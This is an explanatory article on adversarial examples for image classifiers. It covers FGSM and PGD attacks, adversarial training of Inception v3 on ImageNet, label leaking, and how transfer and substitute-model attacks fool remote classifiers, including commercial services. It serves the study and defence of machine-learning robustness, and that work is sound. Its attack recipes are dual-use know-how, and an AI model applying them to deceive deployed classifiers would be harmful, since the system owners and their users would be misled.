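# Adversarial training at scale, and the indirect robustness that comes from attacks failing to transfer between networks

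## Adversarial examples, attackers and the idea of training on attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks harder to mislead. While a network is learning, a program searches for inputs that make it fail, and the network then trains on them, either alongside ordinary inputs or in place of them. Researchers first tried the method in 2013 and 2014 on small sets of images. They have since applied it to ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs, then to a billion images, and also to large language models.

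### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier takes in the numbers that make up an image (one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour) and returns a label from a fixed list. It calculates a score for each label using adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes many millions of them, and picks the label with the highest score. Engineers set the weights by reducing the loss, a measure of the classifier's error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. During training, a computer calculates the gradient on a batch of labelled images, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands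 of times.

The same calculation works for pixels. With the weights held fixed, it gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to try to make the classifier fail on that image.

By 2004, spammers were already evading learned filters by padding their messages with innocent words. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that very small changes can fool image classifiers. For a correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and they succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the changes were hard to see, yet AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, labelled all the altered images "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples,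 meaning inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice.

Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

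### Budgets and attackers

"Too small to notice" is hard to put into a formula, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, ε usually limits each pixel value separately. If δ is the list of changes, its L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign, and the attacker must keep this norm at or below ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of ε = 8 lets every pixel value change at once, each by up to 8 units, or about 3% of the range. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.031.

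The budget is convenient but leaves out many kinds of change. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) mention small rotations and shifts of the image as natural changes that such a limit does not capture. A network that resists every change within ε = 8 may still misclassify a slightly tilted photograph.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards agency's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. In work on image classifiers, the distinction usually depends on access to the weights, because an attacker who has them can compute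 gradients. Few real attackers have this much access, but white-box tests are still useful because they show how a model performs in the worst case.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to simple arithmetic in high dimensions. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

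score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can change each input by 0.01. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 10. If the classifier answers "cat" for scores above zero and a photograph of a dog scores −5, the altered photograph scores +5 and is classified as a cat.

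If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The worst-case change has a hundred times the effect of the random one, although each input moves by the same amount in both. The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because the worst case grows in proportion to n and the random case only in proportion to √n. With 100 inputs, the worst case would be 0.1 and the random case 0.01. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

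Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network behaves like one big sum over short distances. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. The most common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along an adversarial direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide, unbroken stretch. Szegedy and colleagues had instead suspected that adversarial examples lie scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals.

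The linear account is only a good first approximation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found successful changes that run partly against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget.

### One step and many steps

If the loss were a straight slope, the best attack would follow directly from the example above: move every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

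x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. The attack needs only one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a computationally intensive search for each one.

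FGSM is the best possible attack on a truly linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. An FGSM attack with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

For a deep network the slope at the starting point can mislead after a long step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes short steps and looks again after each:

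xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)), from x − ε to x + ε )

The attack begins at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient at the current image xₜ and moves every pixel by a small amount α. The clip operation (the "projection" in the name) then returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to within that limit. In practice it also keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. In one set-up, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14, so clipping is needed to keep it within the budget. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

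There is no proof that PGD finds the worst change available. Mądry and colleagues tested how close it comes by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places but reached similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not rule out rare, much worse points that gradients do not lead to.

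### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the search for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the maximization, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the change δ within the budget that increases the loss on this image the most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. FGSM and PGD both solve the inner problem approximately. PGD gets closer to the maximum than FGSM but takes more computation.

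In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The program attacks each image in a batch using the network's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. It has to attack again for the next batch because the weights have changed, and adversarial examples made with the old weights may no longer fool the network.

Each update treats the altered image as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. It shows that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope computed with the worst alteration held fixed, so the defender can ignore the attacker's reaction for one small step. Neural networks do not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, because ReLUs have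 kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

If the formula's inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on that image. But an attack program returns only the worst change it finds, and the true maximum may be higher than the loss from that change. Training against a weak attack can therefore lower the measured loss while other permitted changes still fool the network.

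Before FGSM was introduced, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a changing pool of adversarial examples into training, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues later gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, which reduced the MNIST error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. As in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel, so they seldom give the network anything hard to learn from. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) then applied the approach to ImageNet.

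Resisting worst-case attacks also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### Transfer and the substitute model

An attacker without the weights cannot compute the gradient in either formula, but he may not need to. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made on one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training data. This is called transfer, and in their tests it depended heavily on the size of the change. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made with the smallest changes that would fool a network from the first half caused errors on only 5.9% of images in a network from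 the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise stayed at 2.7%.

Researchers usually report a transfer rate, which is the share of examples fooling the source network that also fool the target. The rate excludes examples that fail to fool the source, so an attack can fool its source nearly every time and still have a low transfer rate.

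Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a change to the input that raises one network's error tends to raise the other's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a classifier of a very different kind, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their explanation did not cover every shared mistake.

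Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, an attacker can develop them on his own model and then use them against someone else's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the labels that a remote model returns. He has the remote model label a few images of the kind it classifies and trains a substitute on the results. He then adds new images chosen to show where the labels change, has them labelled, and trains again. He has the substitute's gradients, so he can run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting examples to the remote model. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed only 800 queries to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by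 Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. The researchers had set up these models themselves through the companies' public services, so the results show that the method works remotely but are weaker evidence about products with their own defences.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and the number means little without both. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 8, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

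Weak attacks made many published defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one cause. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's answers. The vanished gradient is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer help an attack find a model's weaknesses although the weaknesses remain.

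Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, is a white-box attack of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used as its testbed, ranked more than 120 defended models by it.

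Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence, so a stricter test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence. For example, if a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, though nearly all had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

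A model has direct robustness if it resists the strongest known attack on it, even when the attacker can read its weights. It has indirect robustness if inputs that fool it exist within the budget but an attacker without its weights struggles to produce them. The term "indirect robustness" goes back to Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet study.

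## The first adversarial training of a large ImageNet classifier

Kurakin and colleagues, then at Google Brain and OpenAI, were the first to try adversarial training on ImageNet, where a classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels. They used Google's Inception v3 network and presented their results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. The software library timm still distributes an adversarially trained copy, which has 23.9 million weights according to timm's *Model card for inception_v3.tf_adv_in1k*.

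They tested each network on 50,000 images not used in training. Their main measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring. Accuracy below means top-1 unless otherwise stated.

### The training procedure

Each update of the weights began with a batch of 32 images. The program attacked 16 of them using the network's current weights, put the altered images in place of the originals, and then updated the weights on the mixed batch. In the earlier MNIST work, Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on both versions of every image. The new loss let the researchers choose how much the attacked images counted:

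loss = [ sum of L over the 16 clean images + λ · sum of L over the 16 attacked images ] / (16 + 16λ)

L is the ordinary loss on one image. Kurakin and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so the denominator is 20.8 and the attacked half of the batch carries 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight.

They also varied the number of attacked images per batch. With 4 out of 32, the network classified 65.8% of images correctly under a one-step attack at ε = 16, against 29.7% without adversarial training. With 16, accuracy under the attack was 75.4%. Attacking all 32 raised this by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.6% to 76.3%, so they chose 16.

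Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which the small networks used in earlier adversarial training lacked. A batch normalisation layer rescales each of the network's internal values using the average and spread of that value across the current batch, so how the network processes an image during training depends on the other images in the batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and attacked images in the same batch. But Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that when training used stronger, multi-step attacks, normalising clean and attacked images together made the network much less robust.

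When Kurakin and colleagues used the same perturbation budget ε throughout training, the network became robust only to changes of that size. They therefore drew a new ε for each attacked image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16. About seven in ten attacked images received an ε below 8.

They reported the problem with a fixed ε but did not explain it. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, later offered an explanation based on experiments with CIFAR-10. A one-step attack with a fixed ε always makes the full-size change, so the network learns the correct label for the fully changed image but never trains on the images in between. It can therefore classify a photograph of a dog correctly before the change and after all of it, yet get it wrong after half the change.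 Kim and colleagues looked for these intermediate errors by testing 100 points along the attack direction for each image. In a network trained with one-step attacks at ε = 8, the errors appeared in the 22nd pass through the data, just as its accuracy under PGD collapsed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared changes of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full size and also found that smaller changes did more damage than full-size ones after such a collapse.

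Drawing ε at random fills this gap because it spreads the training images along the line from the original to the edge of the budget. But they still lie on that line, and a multi-step attack can leave it by changing direction after each step. Researchers still debate the deeper cause of the collapse. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, from 2026, traces it to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the gradient with respect to the pixels.

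Training ran on 50 machines, and each contributed a batch of 32 images to every update, for a total of 1,600. The full run of about 150,000 updates used 240 million images, or nearly 190 passes through the ImageNet training set. Accuracy peaked between 130,000 and 150,000 updates. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, which let the researchers start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Waiting longer to introduce adversarial examples, up to 40,000 updates, hardly affected clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under large-budget attacks by up to 4%.

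### Label leaking and the choice of attack

FGSM was the obvious attack to train on because it takes little compute, but a network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 87.0% on the same images after an attack at ε = 16, and 88.7% after one at ε = 8. The attack at ε = 16 must have changed the network's answer from wrong to right on at least one image in ten.

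Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, so that label helps determine which pixels go up and which go down. The resulting patterns are simple, because each comes from a single gradient and moves almost every pixel by exactly ε. Training pairs these patterns with the correct labels, so the network can lower its loss by learning which pattern goes with which label. The test images are made the same way, again using the true label. If the network misclassifies a clean photograph of a dog as a wolf, it may still classify the FGSM version as a dog, because it has learned to associate the added pattern with the label "dog".

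The 87.0% is therefore not evidence of robustness. A real attacker can usually see that the photograph shows a dog, but does not have to use a method that reveals that label to the classifier.

To avoid the leak, an attack has to work without the true label. Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the label the network considers least likely:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

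Here y_LL is the label the network rates least likely. The sign in front of ε is negative because the attack is meant to lower the loss for this wrong label, making the network more likely to choose it. The altered image now depends only on the original image and the weights, so it cannot contain information about the true label that the original lacked. When this attack was used for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked images at ε = 16, so the attack once again lowered accuracy.

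Some other attacks without the true label were much less useful for training. Kurakin and colleagues compared several after 90,000 updates, using FGSM at ε = 16 as the test:

| One-step method used in training | Clean images | FGSM at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Towards the least likely label | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Towards a random label | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Away from the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
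| Random noise, +ε or −ε for each pixel | 76.5% | 32.7% |

An attack that moves an image away from its predicted label looks almost the same as FGSM, since the prediction is usually correct, yet training on it gained only 3.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain why, but they recommended using the predicted label in place of the true one when testing robustness.

Multi-step attacks did not leak labels even when they used the true label. Kurakin and colleagues presumed that repeated steps produce more varied patterns, which are harder to recognise. They also found that Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier MNIST classifier leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

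Mądry and colleagues described label leaking more generally as overfitting, because FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can fit them without learning to resist any others. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, disputed that the effect depends on the attack using the true label. On CIFAR-10 they saw higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack had not used it. To find out why, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the attacked image. In a network trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues, the two were slightly negatively correlated for budgets between 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a one-step attack can overshoot a peak in the loss.

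The ImageNet results mostly support the original explanation, because accuracy under the least-likely-label attack stayed below clean accuracy at every budget tested. But in the main experiment, accuracy under this attack rose slightly with the budget, from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. A larger budget should not help the network, so the effect that Na and colleagues describe may also have contributed slightly.

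### One-step and multi-step results

Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on the least-likely-label attack, then tested it against that attack and two multi-step ones. One multi-step attack repeats the step towards the least likely label, and the other repeats FGSM. Both start from the unaltered image rather than a random point, change each pixel by 1 per step, and take 20 steps when ε = 16.

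| Attack in the test | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
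| Multi-step FGSM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Multi-step FGSM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Against the one-step attack at ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, and top-5 accuracy from 57.2% to 91.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. On small data sets, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser, preventing a network from fitting its training images too closely, which helps when there are few labelled images. ImageNet classifiers of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so restraining the fit further could do more harm than good.

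The gain almost disappeared when the attacker took more than one step. Under a multi-step attack towards the least likely label at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under multi-step FGSM, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network at every ε tested. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later found gradient masking in the same network, so even the one-step gain overstated its robustness.

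Changing the activation function, the simple function that a network applies to its internal values, helped only against multi-step attacks that made small changes. One alternative to the ReLU shrinks large values back towards zero. It raised accuracy under the multi-step least-likely-label attack from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. It also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on clean images and by almost ten points under the one-step attack at ε = 16.

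Kurakin and colleagues tried the natural remedy, which was to train on multi-step examples. The training took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They published no figures for these runs. They guessed that resisting so many different changes might take "much larger models".

The attack used in the 2016 training may have been part of the problem. Mądry and colleagues soon succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using PGD, which starts from a random point. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) identified the missing random start as a weakness of the 2016 attempt. But adding it was not enough, at least for Inception v3. When they trained that network on ImageNet with PGD, its accuracy under the strongest of their white-box attacks was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016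 network.

### Larger networks

Kurakin and colleagues tested larger networks, but only with one-step training. They first made Inception v3 deeper by adding two more of the blocks of layers it is built from. The deeper network reached 74.4% accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16, half a point more than the standard network. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the standard network.

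Adding blocks changes several features of a network at once, so they also ran a more controlled experiment in which they changed only the number of filters in each convolutional layer of Inception v3. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to a local pattern in the image. They multiplied the number of filters by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2, and at each size they trained one network normally and another adversarially. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer has twice as many filters and each filter receives twice as many inputs, so the largest network had around 90 million weights.

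Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness by dividing a network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. They used this ratio because larger networks were also more accurate on clean images, so higher accuracy under attack would not by itself have shown greater robustness. A ratio of 1 means that the attack has no effect. In the results above for the one-step attack at ε = 16, the ratio is 29.5/78.4 = 0.38 for the ordinary network and 73.9/77.6 = 0.95 for the adversarially trained one.

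With ordinary training, the ratio was highest for networks of intermediate size. Kurakin and colleagues thought the largest ones might be overfitting. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising with size, and at twice the usual number of filters it came close to 1 for one-step attacks. For multi-step attacks it also tended to rise with size, but it never came close to 1.

The experiment could not show how far this trend continues, since the ratio was still rising at the largest size that could be trained. With only one network per size and type of training, it also could not separate small differences from chance. More importantly, none of these networks was trained on multi-step examples, so the experiment did not test the guess that a much larger network would benefit from them. The clearest gains were against one-step attacks, which gradient masking can make fail even when the network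 is not robust.

Mądry and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence on MNIST. They trained versions of a small network on PGD examples, doubling the size each time, and the loss on those examples fell as size increased. Xie and Yuille later found that greater depth helped multi-step training on ImageNet too. But in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had no network that withstood a multi-step white-box attack. They could offer only indirect protection against such attacks, based on their finding that multi-step adversarial examples transfer to other networks less often than one-step ones.

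## The argument that weak transfer between networks protects a model

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the weak transfer of multi-step examples "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". They gave this conclusion in a single sentence. Spelled out, it rests on four premises:

- The attacker cannot see the model's weights.
- Only multi-step attacks fool the adversarially trained model.
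- Multi-step examples made on one network seldom fool another.
- The attacker has no other way to find inputs that fool the model.

If all four are true, the attacker will rarely succeed. Researchers have since found exceptions to each. But they have also found very weak transfer in a case Kurakin and colleagues did not test, where the target already resists strong white-box attacks.

### Transfer between four Inception networks

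Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The others were an Inception v3 with a different activation function and the newer Inception v4. For each pair, they altered 1,000 randomly chosen test images on the source network and ran them through both networks. They left images that the source already misclassified out of the transfer rate, while the error rates cover all 1,000. The results from one copy of Inception v3 to the other at ε = 16 were:

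| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate of the source | Error rate of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 65% | 52% |
| Multi-step FGSM | 46% | 78% | 51% |
| Multi-step, least likely label | 13% | 100% | 32% |

An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of images without any attack, so the least-likely-label attack added only about 10 points to the target's error rate, while FGSM added about 30.

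The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who tries each example on his own network first and sends only those that work. If he instead alters every image and sends them all, the relevant measure is the target's error rate. On that measure, multi-step FGSM was practically as good as FGSM, with error rates of 51% and 52%, because it fooled the source more often, which made up for its lower transfer rate. By a rough calculation, the source classifies about 780 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack. FGSM turns roughly 430 of those into errors, and 56% of them, about 240, also fool the target. Multi-step FGSM turns roughly 560 into errors, and 46% of them, about 260, also fool the target.

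Most of the support for weak transfer comes from the 13% transfer rate of the least-likely-label attack. Unlike FGSM, that attack takes many steps and aims at one particular wrong label. The transfer tables do not include its one-step version, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the extra steps. FGSM and multi-step FGSM differ only in the number of steps, and the transfer rate fell by just 10 points between them.

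The top-5 accuracy results are more favourable to the argument. The transfer rate was 50% for FGSM, 15% for multi-step FGSM and 8% for the least-likely-label attack. Sending every image no longer compensated for multi-step FGSM's lower transfer rate, since the target's top-5 error rate was 17% under that attack and 28% under FGSM.

The other pairs of networks gave similar top-1 results. Transfer rates ranged from 47% to 59% for FGSM, from 30% to 46% for multi-step FGSM and from 9% to 15% for the least-likely-label attack. Transfer also increased with the perturbation budget, ε. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has a reason to use a larger budget than they need to fool their own network.

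### Overfitting to the source network

The attack that most reliably fooled its source network transferred least well to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but they did not test this.

Two other groups found evidence for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. For most images, the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet when they mapped how each network labelled altered versions of one photograph, the regions with the correct label had very similar outlines. An example outside that shared outline fools all the networks. But the region for one network, VGG-16, also had a small hole where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label, and an attack that ends in such a hole fools only the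 network it was made on.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, tested the effect of additional steps more directly. They attacked Inception v3 with multi-step FGSM at ε = 16 and increased the number of steps from 1 to 10. The examples fooled the other three networks less often as the number of steps grew. Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model, with the source networks as the training data and success on a new network as the equivalent of a model's success on new images.

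### The missing test

The conclusion was about protecting an adversarially trained model, but the 2016 transfer tests used four networks of one family, none of them adversarially trained. Adversarial training might remove weaknesses that a network shares with ordinary ones, which would make transfer even rarer, or it might leave them in place. The adversarially trained Inception v3 was almost as weak as the ordinary one against multi-step white-box attacks, so there was little reason to assume that its weaknesses were different.

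The evidence that only multi-step attacks fool the trained model is also incomplete. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one type of one-step attack made the network more robust to every other type they tried. But they made those test examples on the trained network itself, where gradient masking can make a one-step attack fail even when examples made on another network would succeed. The size of the changes also matters. Papernot and colleagues had fooled networks trained on small adversarial changes by doubling the size of the changes in the attack, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) recount in *RobustBlack*.

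### Momentum, several sources and varied inputs

If multi-step attacks transfer badly because they overfit, an attacker can try the usual remedies for overfitting. Dong and colleagues began with momentum, a standard technique for training networks. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total g of all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

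xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary multi-step attack. Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps of size α = ε/T, no pixel can change by more than ε.

For example, suppose the normalised slopes for one pixel over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, in some small unit. The ordinary attack raises the pixel twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the momentum attack raises it all three times. Momentum thus keeps a brief reversal caused by a peculiarity of the source network from changing the direction in which the pixel moves.

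Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. They used 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, so ordinary errors do not inflate the success rates:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Multi-step FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
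| Multi-step FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the multi-step attack more than doubled its success on each of the other networks, putting it well ahead of FGSM, and did not weaken it on the source network. Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions than in the ordinary attack, as one would expect if momentum helps the search avoid holes. Dong and colleagues suggested that momentum may also help because steadier steps make the total change to the image larger, so part of the gain may come from using more of the budget.

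A second remedy is more training data, which here means more source networks. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2016. They made examples on four networks at once, and a fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly. When they used only one source, other networks classified between 5% and 39% correctly, even though the changes to the images were larger. Their results are not directly comparable with those at ε = 16, because they did not cap the change to each pixel. With four sources, the root-mean-square change was about 17 units, slightly more than an attacker could reach at ε = 16 by changing every pixel by the maximum allowed.

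Liu and colleagues also tried to make networks give a particular wrong label. Other networks gave the chosen label for at most 4% of images made on one source network, but when four networks were used as sources, the fifth gave it for 11% to 46%. They then sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose training data and design they did not know. Of 100 images made on VGG-16 alone to produce a chosen label, 57 received labels unrelated to their true content, and 76 did with four sources. They had to judge these results by eye because Clarifai used its own set of labels.

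Dong and colleagues added momentum to attacks that used several source networks at once. They averaged the networks' logits, the scores a network converts to probabilities, and attacked the average as though it came from one network. They made examples on three networks and tested them on Inception v3, which the attack had not used. One-step FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, multi-step FGSM on 72.1%, and multi-step FGSM with momentum on 87.9%. Multi-step FGSM also beat one-step FGSM when each of the other three networks was the target. With several sources, then, multi-step examples transferred better than one-step examples even without momentum, the reverse of the 2016 finding.

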